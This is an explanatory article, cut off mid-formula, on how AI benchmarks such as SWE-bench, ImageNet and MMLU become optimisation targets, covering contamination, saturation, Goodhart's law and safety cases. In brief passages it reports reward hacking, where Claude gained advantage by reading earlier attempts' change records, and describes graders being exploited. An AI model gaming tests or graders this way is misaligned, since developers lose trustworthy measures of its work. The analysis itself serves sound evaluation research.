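# AI benchmarks as targets: capability gains without safety guarantees

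## What a benchmark measures and what a safety guarantee would require

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most well-known benchmarks measure capability, meaning how much mathematics, science or programming a system can do. Developers tune their systems to score well on them, and the systems' abilities have grown quickly. Whether a system is safe to use is a separate question, and it is much less clear how much researchers can learn about that from the scores.

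### A bug report, a patch and hidden tests

Django is a free software framework for building websites. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported a flaw in Django's username check. The check should have allowed only letters, digits and a few symbols such as "@" and "+". But its pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in the programming language Python also matches just before a line break at the end of a text, so Django accepted usernames that ended with an invisible line break. Grosse suggested ending the pattern with `\Z`, which matches only at the true end, and a contributor made the change.

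Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned thousands of such episodes into a benchmark for language models, and the username bug is one of its tasks. The model receives the bug report and the complete code from before the repair, and must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, one set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct repair, so a failure there means that the patch has broken something else. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's own tests, shows what such a check looks like. It lists a username ending in a line break among the names Django must reject, and "René" among those it must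 accept. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

A grader decides whether an answer counts as correct. SWE-bench's grader is a program, though other benchmarks may use a person or another model. It can catch subtle mistakes. In one task, from a documentation tool, a model edited the right function but ignored a setting that users can switch on or off. A test with the setting off exposed the mistake.

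Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved a reported issue, came with tests, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The average report is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code, of which the human fix changed about 33. A system's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. The best system in the original evaluation, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers remove faulty tasks and published a selection of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score on that set was 80.9%.

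A benchmark score should reflect ability on unseen cases, so developers need a held-out test set of questions that they keep out of training. When Jimenez and colleagues trained their own model, they took their 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) goes further and releases only 24 of the 100 tasks in a newer coding benchmark, keeping the rest private.

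Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their score or by users' votes. Rankings can look more certain than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first in Pigott's comparison with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7%, but the difference is not statistically significant. A top ranking is still worth money. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), AI companies promote new models with coding scores, and other companies use those scores to decide which tools to buy.

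### Hill-climbing

Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a system and keeping whatever raises a chosen score. Suppose a developer wants a higher score on SWE-bench Verified. It trains eight versions of a model that differ in, for example, the mix of training data or the length of training. It runs each version on the 500 tasks, and the scores range from 58 to 66 percent. It keeps the version that scored 66, makes eight new variants of it and scores those. After a dozen rounds the score may be far above where it began, without anyone having needed to understand why any particular change helped.

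Using benchmarks as targets is ordinary engineering practice. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing systems that carry out tasks with software tools, recommends capability tests with a low initial pass rate because they give a team "a hill to climb". The team can then measure the effect of a change instead of guessing, and can try hundreds of changes without exposing users to any of them.

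Choosing versions by their benchmark score selects only for what the grader checks. If no test covers outgoing traffic, two versions that fix the same bugs get the same score even if one also copies the user's files to an outside server, and the engineers may well keep the wrong one. Anthropic advises teams to rerun older tests as they raise the score, so that gains in one area don't hide losses in another, but this protects only qualities that someone has written a test for. Part of the top version's lead is also usually luck, which is another reason to check the final version on held-out questions.

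In this cycle, people use the score to help choose between finished versions. The score affects the model only through that choice, and picking one version out of eight conveys at most three bits of information. Reinforcement learning uses a score much more directly. The model attempts a task, the grader marks the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make behaviour that earned a high mark, or reward, more likely. This repeats, perhaps many thousands of times.

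A weak grader does more damage when it is used to train a model than when it is used to compare versions. Engineers who compare versions with a grader that accepts a bad patch may choose a slightly worse one. If the grader keeps accepting such patches throughout a reinforcement learning run, the training strengthens whatever habit produced them. A careful developer trains the model on other tasks and saves the benchmark for comparing versions, but habits learned from one set of tests can carry over to another.

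### How a score can come apart from its meaning

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. For example, when given only the identification code for the username bug task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task's text and the exact fix.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A saturated benchmark can still show that a system has become worse, but it can hardly show that one has improved.

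Reward hacking means earning a high score by a route the task's designer did not intend. Anthropic noticed a mild form of this in its internal tests, where its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the record of code changes left by earlier attempts.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, even if nobody cheats. Anthropic warns that a team that tests only whether its system searches the web when it should might end up with one that searches for almost everything. Such a system would score perfectly on the test.

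Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality it is said to measure. SWE-bench directly measures how many patches pass a set of tests, which is narrower than "software engineering ability". Jimenez and colleagues themselves cautioned that passing tests cannot guarantee reliable performance, since the models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. The gap between what is measured and the quality of interest is wider for safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm the model does.

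### Capability, typical behaviour and assured safety

People who cite a high score often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a system can do something, that it usually behaves well, and that it will not cause serious harm in use.

Capability is the easiest to establish. A modest number of successes is enough if the grader is sound and the answers were not in the training data. Failures are weaker evidence of inability, because the engineers may have given poor instructions or the task may be impossible. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. A valid capability score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the system can do.

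Typical behaviour, which researchers also call propensity, describes how often a system acts in a certain way. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. Testers would learn nothing about either its coding skill or its restraint by measuring the other. To learn how a system usually behaves, they need to run many trials under conditions like those of real use, and read what it did along the way as well as check the result.

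How often a system succeeds matters even when measuring only competence, and a single average hides variation between runs. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Pigott ran each of seven models five times on every task, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs.

Assured safety is harder still because it covers uncommon cases, such as a rare input, a clever attacker, or a connection to another system that the designers never considered. One lapse in 10,000 tasks would be excellent typical behaviour, but over a million tasks it means about a hundred lapses, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. Safety engineers therefore treat risk as a combination of severity and likelihood, and for some systems they set a target probability of dangerous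 failure. Yu and colleagues want AI testers to do the same. On this view, a safety guarantee is a well-supported claim that the risk is below a level somebody has judged acceptable, though nobody can show that it is zero.

Safety also depends on where and how a system is used. Suppose a software company and a hospital use the same coding system. At the company, it proposes patches, and an engineer reads each one before anything changes. At the hospital, it alters live software on its own. Its benchmark score is the same in both places. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks can support compliance with European AI law, calls this context of use "affordances" and holds that the law's "systemic risks" arise from how affordances interact with capabilities and propensities.

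The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, gives some idea of the work involved. Before release, a developer identifies the serious risks a model poses, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. After release, it keeps testing and monitoring the model and takes account of serious incidents. Automated tests are part of this process, but the decision about acceptable risk depends on much more than their results.

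### Safety cases, and where a capability score fits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the coding system, the main claim might be that it will not damage customers' data while fixing bugs at a particular company. Narrower claims support it: the system works on a copy of the code and cannot reach live data, an engineer reviews every patch, and reviewers catch nearly all the harmful ones. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, specialists could try to break out of the isolated copy, or plant faulty patches to see how many the reviewers miss. A critic can then challenge a specific part of the argument.

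A low SWE-bench score supports the claim that a system is too weak to do much damage. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) treats coding ability in roughly this way, describing the ability to complete software tasks without human help as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. When scores rise, the developer loses that reason for confidence and needs another. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes comparison with capability thresholds as the typical practice, and objects that it estimates what a model can do but not the actual risk.

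A high score is evidence that a system makes fewer mistakes, which matters for safety. A better programmer may well leave fewer security holes by accident, and a system that interprets its instructions correctly is less likely to delete the wrong file. But skill can also be used to cause harm. Yu and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. The newer model's output is more coherent and draws on more knowledge, but one might still judge the model less safe because it can produce harmful output, such as help with weapon design, that GPT-2 could not.

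A higher capability score does not necessarily mean a safer system. The score might have risen because of contamination or a lenient grader, with no real gain on unseen tasks. A real gain might leave the system's typical behaviour unchanged or make it worse. Even a system that typically behaves better could be more dangerous overall, if its added ability lets it do greater harm when it does behave badly or when someone deliberately misuses it.

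## The historical record: how test sets came to steer AI research

AI research went on for about thirty years without shared tests. In the United States, the main funder was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which gave a few leading laboratories large grants with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of the field, draws on 45 interviews, archives and publication records. It reports that many DARPA managers could not follow the technical work, so they judged results by watching which speakers at meetings seemed confident and which were sweating. The researchers showed programs that solved puzzles or moved blocks around in a simulated world, but these rarely worked on larger problems.

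Speech recognition and machine translation had especially bad reputations. *Why HLT Works* (2015), a talk on language technology by the linguist Mark Liberman, traces this to John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive whose team had built the first transistor. In 1966 Pierce chaired a committee that wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation. Three years later he wrote to an acoustics journal that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. Funding for both fields mostly stopped until the mid-1980s.

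### The common task method

When DARPA resumed funding speech recognition, it had to show that it was not paying for showmanship again, so it set a contest. Accounts differ on whose idea this was. Koch and Peterson credit a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, with the proposal and his colleague Charles Wayne with the first contest, in 1987. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), give much of the credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM. Church and Hestness write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that nobody in America could have got any other sort of programme funded at the time.

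The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), lists the parts of what Liberman named the common task framework. Everyone gets the same public set of training examples, each with its correct answer. Competitors build rules to predict the answers. A referee then runs each rule on test examples that no competitor has seen and reports the score automatically. DARPA hired the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to guard the hidden examples and act as referee.

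In speech recognition, the score was the share of words that a system transcribed correctly from new recordings. Researchers accepted that this was crude, since getting "the" wrong lowered the score as much as getting "not" wrong. Two systems competed in 1987. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, applied hand-written rules about language. The other, from BBN Technologies, was a hidden Markov model, which estimates statistically what words most probably produced a given sound. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model beat the rule-based system narrowly in 1987 and by a wide margin a year later, when DARPA invited five more teams, and these results did more to settle the dispute than years of argument had.

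Donoho reports Liberman's observation that in later contests the error rate falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, until it nears a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. A field that cuts its error by a fifth each year, for example, will halve it in about three years. Most of this comes from small improvements, and even a 1% change can be reason to celebrate. Automatic scoring made small improvements worth pursuing because researchers could see them at once. Raji and colleagues cite Church's recollection that researchers had once updated their results about twice a year, and could now test an idea every hour. In the abstract of a 2011 talk at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Liberman wrote that a guard against fraud had turned out to be an extraordinarily effective way for researchers to exchange methods, perhaps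 mainly because newcomers could join more easily.

Researchers in other fields copied the method. In face recognition, NIST complained that before its programme began in 1993, only a few algorithms had reported results on a common set of images, so nobody could compare them properly. As the method spread, researchers began running the tests and publishing the scores themselves, without an independent referee. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers now had the test examples on their own computers, and only a promise kept them from using those examples for training. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts a public leaderboard as one of the standard parts of a benchmark, along with the problem, the divided dataset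 and the metric. According to Koch and Peterson, researchers eventually needed a record score to publish at the main conferences, though a record score did not guarantee publication.

### From ImageNet to agent tests

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had 20 times as many categories as the popular image datasets of its time and 100 times as many images. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest using about 1.3 million of its photographs in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses for each photograph and failed if none was right. The winner failed on 28% of the test photographs in 2010 and on 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, failed on 15%, while the runner-up failed on 26%.

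AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many internal values, or parameters. Koch and Peterson call its design nearly identical to that of a network from 1989, but AlexNet was much larger, with 60 million parameters where the older network had 10,000. Its makers could train it because they ran it on graphics cards built for video games. At the time, many researchers regarded neural networks as a dead end. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls this stigma and says that striking results on a widely understood benchmark were needed to change minds. Wilson thinks the change might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the field's turn to "deep learning", meaning neural networks with many layers, from AlexNet's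 presentation in December 2012. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a deep learning conference the following year.

By 2017 the winning system failed on about 2% of the photographs, and the organisers ended the contest. (Researchers who later re-tested such systems on fresh photographs found lower accuracy but nearly the same ranking.) The best-known tests of language and software skill also filled up, mostly faster:

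| Test | What systems had to do | Early score | Later score | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | Name the object in a photograph | 72% (2010) | 98% (2017) | No single one |
| GLUE | Nine English-language tasks, averaged | About 70 (2018) | 88 (mid-2019) | SuperGLUE |
| SuperGLUE | Eight harder language tasks, averaged | About 71 (2019) | 90 (January 2021) | MMLU and others |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 44% (2020) | 86% (March 2023) | MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam |
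| SWE-bench | Repair reported bugs in real software | 2% (2023) | 81% on the "Verified" selection (February 2026) | SWE-Bench Pro |

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) includes tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is favourable. Its creators wanted to reward systems that, like people, apply what they know about a language across tasks. Within about a year of its release, the best score had passed the 87 that human volunteers achieved. The creators had already prepared SuperGLUE, and systems passed its human score of just under 90 in less than two years.

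MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020 as *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, covers subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Developers had usually trained a system on GLUE's training examples and then scored it on held-back examples of the same kind. With MMLU, a language model already trained on a large part of the internet is given at most five sample questions before it answers. This was a fairer test of general knowledge, but it also meant that nobody had separated the training data from the test questions, because the training data was whatever the developer had collected from the web.

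SWE-bench and similar tests score agents, systems that take a series of actions with software tools. The model searches through a project, edits files and runs programs, which is much closer to paid work than answering MMLU's four-choice questions. The most-used version, SWE-bench Verified, did not last long either. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, citing faulty tasks and leaked answers.

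### How far the pattern extends

Those famous cases may not be typical. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied how datasets are used across machine learning as a whole. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers from the online catalogue Papers With Code, on 133 tasks such as face recognition and machine translation. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. For example, if a task has four datasets and one accounts for 70% of uses and the others for 10% each, the coefficient is 0.60 after the study's correction for small samples.

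That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Researchers were still creating new datasets, but they used them less than the established ones. In more than half of the computer vision tasks, at least 72% of dataset uses involved datasets made for a different task. Language research was an exception, with more datasets of its own and a weaker trend towards concentration. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

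Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration on a few datasets is useful, because scores are comparable only if researchers use the same test, and few institutions can afford to build a large one. But a flaw in a widely used dataset then affects a great deal of research. Face recognition research relied mainly on eight datasets, and their owners have withdrawn two, one over serious ethical violations. The study's main weakness is that its data come from a catalogue, compiled by volunteers and automatic searches, that covers recent work better than older work.

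Koch and Peterson studied methods instead of datasets, searching about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. From 2013 the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply. The numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson attribute this to the incentives benchmarks create. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current record-holder. Larger networks reliably scored higher, and the companies with the most data and computing power could build the largest ones.

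The keyword counts are consistent with that explanation, but they would look much the same if researchers had moved to the method that worked best. The interviews and the older literature are better evidence that something was lost. Papers in the 1990s often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed whether a method could learn from little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced those plots. Koch and Peterson list other qualities that researchers used to weigh against accuracy, including simplicity and whether a person could explain the system's decisions. Nobody decided that these qualities had stopped mattering, but the scores did not measure them. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, likewise says that AI has advanced mainly by trying things and improving performance, without the scientific understanding that usually comes before a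 reliable technology.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, asked how often benchmarks stop separating the best systems. They chose 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly ones that appear in developers' own reports or that other researchers often cite, and took the top five scores on each. Their index compares the gap between first and fifth place with the random error one would expect in that gap:

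R = (first score − fifth score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error using the square root of the number of questions, so that a few very large test sets don't dominate the results. A test with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. If the best system on it scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.82, which they class as high saturation. If the fifth-best scores 80% instead, the index is about 0.02.

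On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That count depends a good deal on the square root. With the full 10,000 questions, a two-point gap would be far larger than chance could explain, and the index would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index using each benchmark's full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although their ranking by saturation barely changed. The count of highly saturated benchmarks is therefore less reliable than the ranking. The index also doesn't distinguish leading systems that have mastered a test from ones that are all stuck at the same mediocre score.

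A benchmark's age and size were the best predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference alone was not statistically significant. Larger test sets were less likely to be saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also report that keeping the test questions private made no difference, but their sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to show much. They stress that saturation can be good news, because if a test is valid and every leading system gets nearly everything right, the systems can do the task.

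### How much credit benchmarks deserve

Hardt's book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet, where thousands of people repeatedly tried to beat one another on the same questions. Deep learning, which won its reputation on ImageNet, went on to work in products that millions of people use, even though according to the textbooks this competition should have produced systems that fitted the quirks of the test and were good for little else.

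Donoho gives the method even more credit, calling it, when combined with a focus on prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. With a shared score, large numbers of people can compete and agree on who won. The winning rule has already passed a test on unseen data, so a company can use it almost immediately. Donoho lists automatic translation and voice recognition on phones among the results. He adds that machine learning has succeeded essentially in those fields that applied the common task method systematically.

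That last observation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Koch and Peterson describe DARPA breaking its problems into tasks that looked attainable and measurable. If funders set contests where they expect progress, contests and progress will coincide even if the contests contribute little. The slow decades before 1987 don't provide a clean comparison either, because computers were far weaker and digital data was scarce. There was no parallel field of AI research with the same computers and funding but no benchmarks. The historical evidence is therefore an association, along with testimony from participants, many of whom built their careers on the method. Their testimony is most persuasive on specific events, such as the 1987 and 1988 speech contests or the reception of AlexNet, where opinion changed soon after a result and participants say the result was the reason.

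Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful but object to what people infer from them. The common task method began with narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where a test on recordings resembles the job and one can check how closely. But ImageNet and GLUE came to stand for "visual understanding" and "language understanding" in general. Raji and colleagues compare this to a children's story in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

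The objection also concerns how the tasks were chosen. A poll of a thousand voters can represent a country because the pollster can draw voters from the whole population. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up understanding a language, so nobody can say what GLUE's nine tasks are a sample of. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmark designers largely took what was convenient. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a later review of language model benchmarks, suggests that this is still common. It found that about half of the benchmarks test abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear, agreed definition, and that 38% reuse material from earlier benchmarks or exams.

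When one family of systems improves on photographs, translation, law questions and software repair within a few years, a broad gain in ability is still a better explanation than a run of lucky tests. The argument is against treating any one score as a measure of general ability. It is stronger against treating one as a measure of safety, because the missing list would then have to include situations that nobody has thought of yet. Small differences between systems' scores can also be unreliable. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should value ideas above leaderboard gains, cites studies in which the choice of test set, or the random starting values used in training, could change results by more than the improvement a paper reported.

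### Scores inside the training process

Scores now also enter training directly, through reinforcement learning. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times. If two of eight attempts pass, the training algorithm makes the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. Nobody has to write a good solution, and the process can run over very many problems without human supervision.

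Developers can therefore use a benchmark with an automatic grader as a template for training material, keeping the format and the grader and filling in new problems. In *SWE-smith* (2025), John Yang and colleagues, including some of SWE-bench's creators, did this by planting bugs in 128 software projects. This produced 50,000 tasks on which the projects' own tests could check a model's repairs. A model trained on successful attempts at such tasks solved 40% of SWE-bench Verified. Researchers call these training setups environments. Environments can raise a model's score on a benchmark without containing any of its questions, so a search for leaked answers will not reveal their effect.

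Shunyu Yao, another of SWE-bench's creators and then a researcher at OpenAI, described the consequences in an April 2025 essay, *The Second Half*. Yao wrote that in the first half of AI's history, researchers won recognition by inventing methods that beat benchmarks, and the benchmarks themselves were an afterthought. By 2025, Yao argued, a general recipe had industrialized the work of raising benchmark scores: train a large model on text, let it reason before it acts, then apply reinforcement learning. A new method designed for one task might gain 5%, while the next general model might gain 30% without targeting that task. Yao expected the same recipe to solve harder benchmarks too, and to do so sooner.

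Yao concluded that researchers should now work on what to measure. Systems had beaten most people at law exams and programming contests, but the economy had hardly changed. Yao suspected that two habits of test design explained this. Benchmarks usually have the system finish a task on its own, whereas real work involves talking to people along the way. They also treat every task as separate, even though an engineer fixes bugs faster after working on the same project for a while.

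Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet and by then ran Safe Superintelligence, offered a different explanation in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when someone points out the second. This behaviour was hard to reconcile with the same models' results on difficult tests. He suggested that companies have whole teams building training environments, and that these teams take their ideas from the benchmarks because they want good results on release day. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but may well have a less impressive career than someone who did nearly as well after 100 hours.

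If Yao is right, more realistic tests would help, and training towards them would produce more useful systems. But if Sutskever is right, developers would build environments to match the new tests too, and the gap would reappear elsewhere. Sutskever was describing the models of 2025 and gave no measurements.

"TasteVal" (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests how well models choose what to try next in research, a choice that hill-climbing had left to people. It gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time so that programming skill could not decide the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. That efficiency had doubled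 about every three months since December 2025. Eight tasks are a small sample of research, but the result matters for how fast scores can rise, because a system that picks better experiments can make progress towards whatever target its developers set.

### Open problems as targets

In 2026 AI companies began using famous unsolved math problems as tests. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars to solve. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Such problems avoid several of the usual faults of benchmarks. They have no answer key that could leak into the training data, and a computer can check every step of a proof if it is in a suitable form.

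Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the practice. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", Terence Tao and colleagues (September 2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they hold that the companies' push to solve famous ones as a benchmark is harming the subject, because mathematicians are after understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it. When people did the solving, solutions mostly brought understanding too, because whoever solved a hard problem had usually had to find a new way of looking at it and could explain it to others. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but no one has an automatic test for whether mathematicians understand it any better.

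## What theory predicts when a score becomes the goal

The medallists' complaint about proofs and understanding is an instance of Goodhart's law, which is named for a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The law alone does not predict how a benchmark will fail or how badly. Later theorists have worked out specific mechanisms, each with assumptions that one can check against how developers use scores.

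### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms of the law. The simplest, regressional, requires only that the measure equal the goal plus random error. Picking the highest score then means picking partly for error, so the highest-scoring of eight versions of a model usually owes some of its lead to luck.

In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal only over the range where people have observed the two together. Suppose a language model grades the written answers in a benchmark. The designers compared its grades with human judgements on answers of a paragraph or two, where longer answers were usually more complete. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that graders of this kind tend to favour length. A developer who tunes a system for high grades may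 end up with one that writes six-page answers, a length at which nobody has compared the grades with human judgements.

The causal form arises when someone raises the score without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking skills. A developer does much the same by training a model on thousands of four-choice questions until it is good at ruling out implausible options. Its MMLU score rises, but its knowledge of law and medicine does not improve. Contamination is a cruder case, because leaked answers raise the score directly.

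The adversarial form involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Interests similarly conflict on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers, because its operators want an accurate ranking while companies want to be at the top. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study by Singh and colleagues that found some companies had privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result.

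One can't tell from a disappointing model which form is responsible. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, therefore treats the four forms as candidate explanations, each needing evidence that its own mechanism was at work. The right fix depends on the form. Adding questions to a test, for example, reduces the effect of luck on the score but won't help if the answers have leaked.

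*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was about. The second objection has some force. Because of random error, the top-scoring model tends to be worse than its score suggests, but a noisy score can still be a good guide to which model to choose.

### Choosing the best of 100 candidates

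A small calculation shows how good a guide it is. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models whose true ability V follows a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test adds a random error N, which has the same distribution and is unrelated to ability:

score = V + N

Because ability and error are independent, the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Ability and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The winner's expected ability is therefore about 1.77, which is well above average but only half of its score.

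Now add a safety trait that the test doesn't measure, such as how reliably a model admits its mistakes. Put it on the same scale, and let r be its correlation with ability. If the trait is unrelated to the test error and the relationship is linear, a model with ability V has an expected trait level of r × V. Choosing the top scorer then changes the trait by 1.77r on average:

| Candidates | Expected top score | Winner's expected ability | Trait if r = 0.3 | Trait if r = 0 | Trait if r = −0.3 |
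|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | +0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

If r is zero, a wider search will not improve the trait. If r is negative, a wider search makes the trait worse, even though the ability gain is real and nobody wanted the trait to get worse.

The relevant r is the correlation among the candidates the developer is choosing between. Eight training runs of the same model may differ in other ways than models from different companies and years do, so a correlation across published models doesn't show what happens inside one company. The trait could also be related to the error. Suppose part of the "error" is skill at pleasing the grader, and models with this skill are less candid about their mistakes. If that correlation is −0.3, choosing the top scorer lowers candour by about 0.53 even when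 candour is unrelated to ability.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as seemingly the easiest to beat, since the developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a score. Here the discount would halve every score. The developer must know how large the error is, and the discount corrects only the estimate. If every candidate's score has the same amount of error, the same model still ranks first, and its safety traits are unchanged.

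In this model a wider search always finds more ability, but that result depends on errors following a bell curve, where huge errors almost never occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal.

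Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the grader that gives it full marks whatever its ability. A developer who tests 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including such a model, and the flaw lowers the winner's expected ability only from 1.77 to 1.60. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63%, and the expected ability falls from 2.29 to 0.84. Testing ten times as many candidates therefore leaves the developer with a worse model, on average.

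### Using the same test again and again

Hill-climbing adds another problem. In the example above, the developer had all 100 candidates before seeing any scores, but in practice each new batch of models depends on how the last batch did. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a held-out test set gives a valid estimate of a model's accuracy because the model was built independently of it. Once developers use the scores to design the next model, that independence is gone, even if they never see the test questions.

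Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, compare how bad this can get with and without feedback. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of models tested. If the developer fixes all k models in advance, the largest gap between a model's test score and its true accuracy grows no faster than

√(log k ÷ n)

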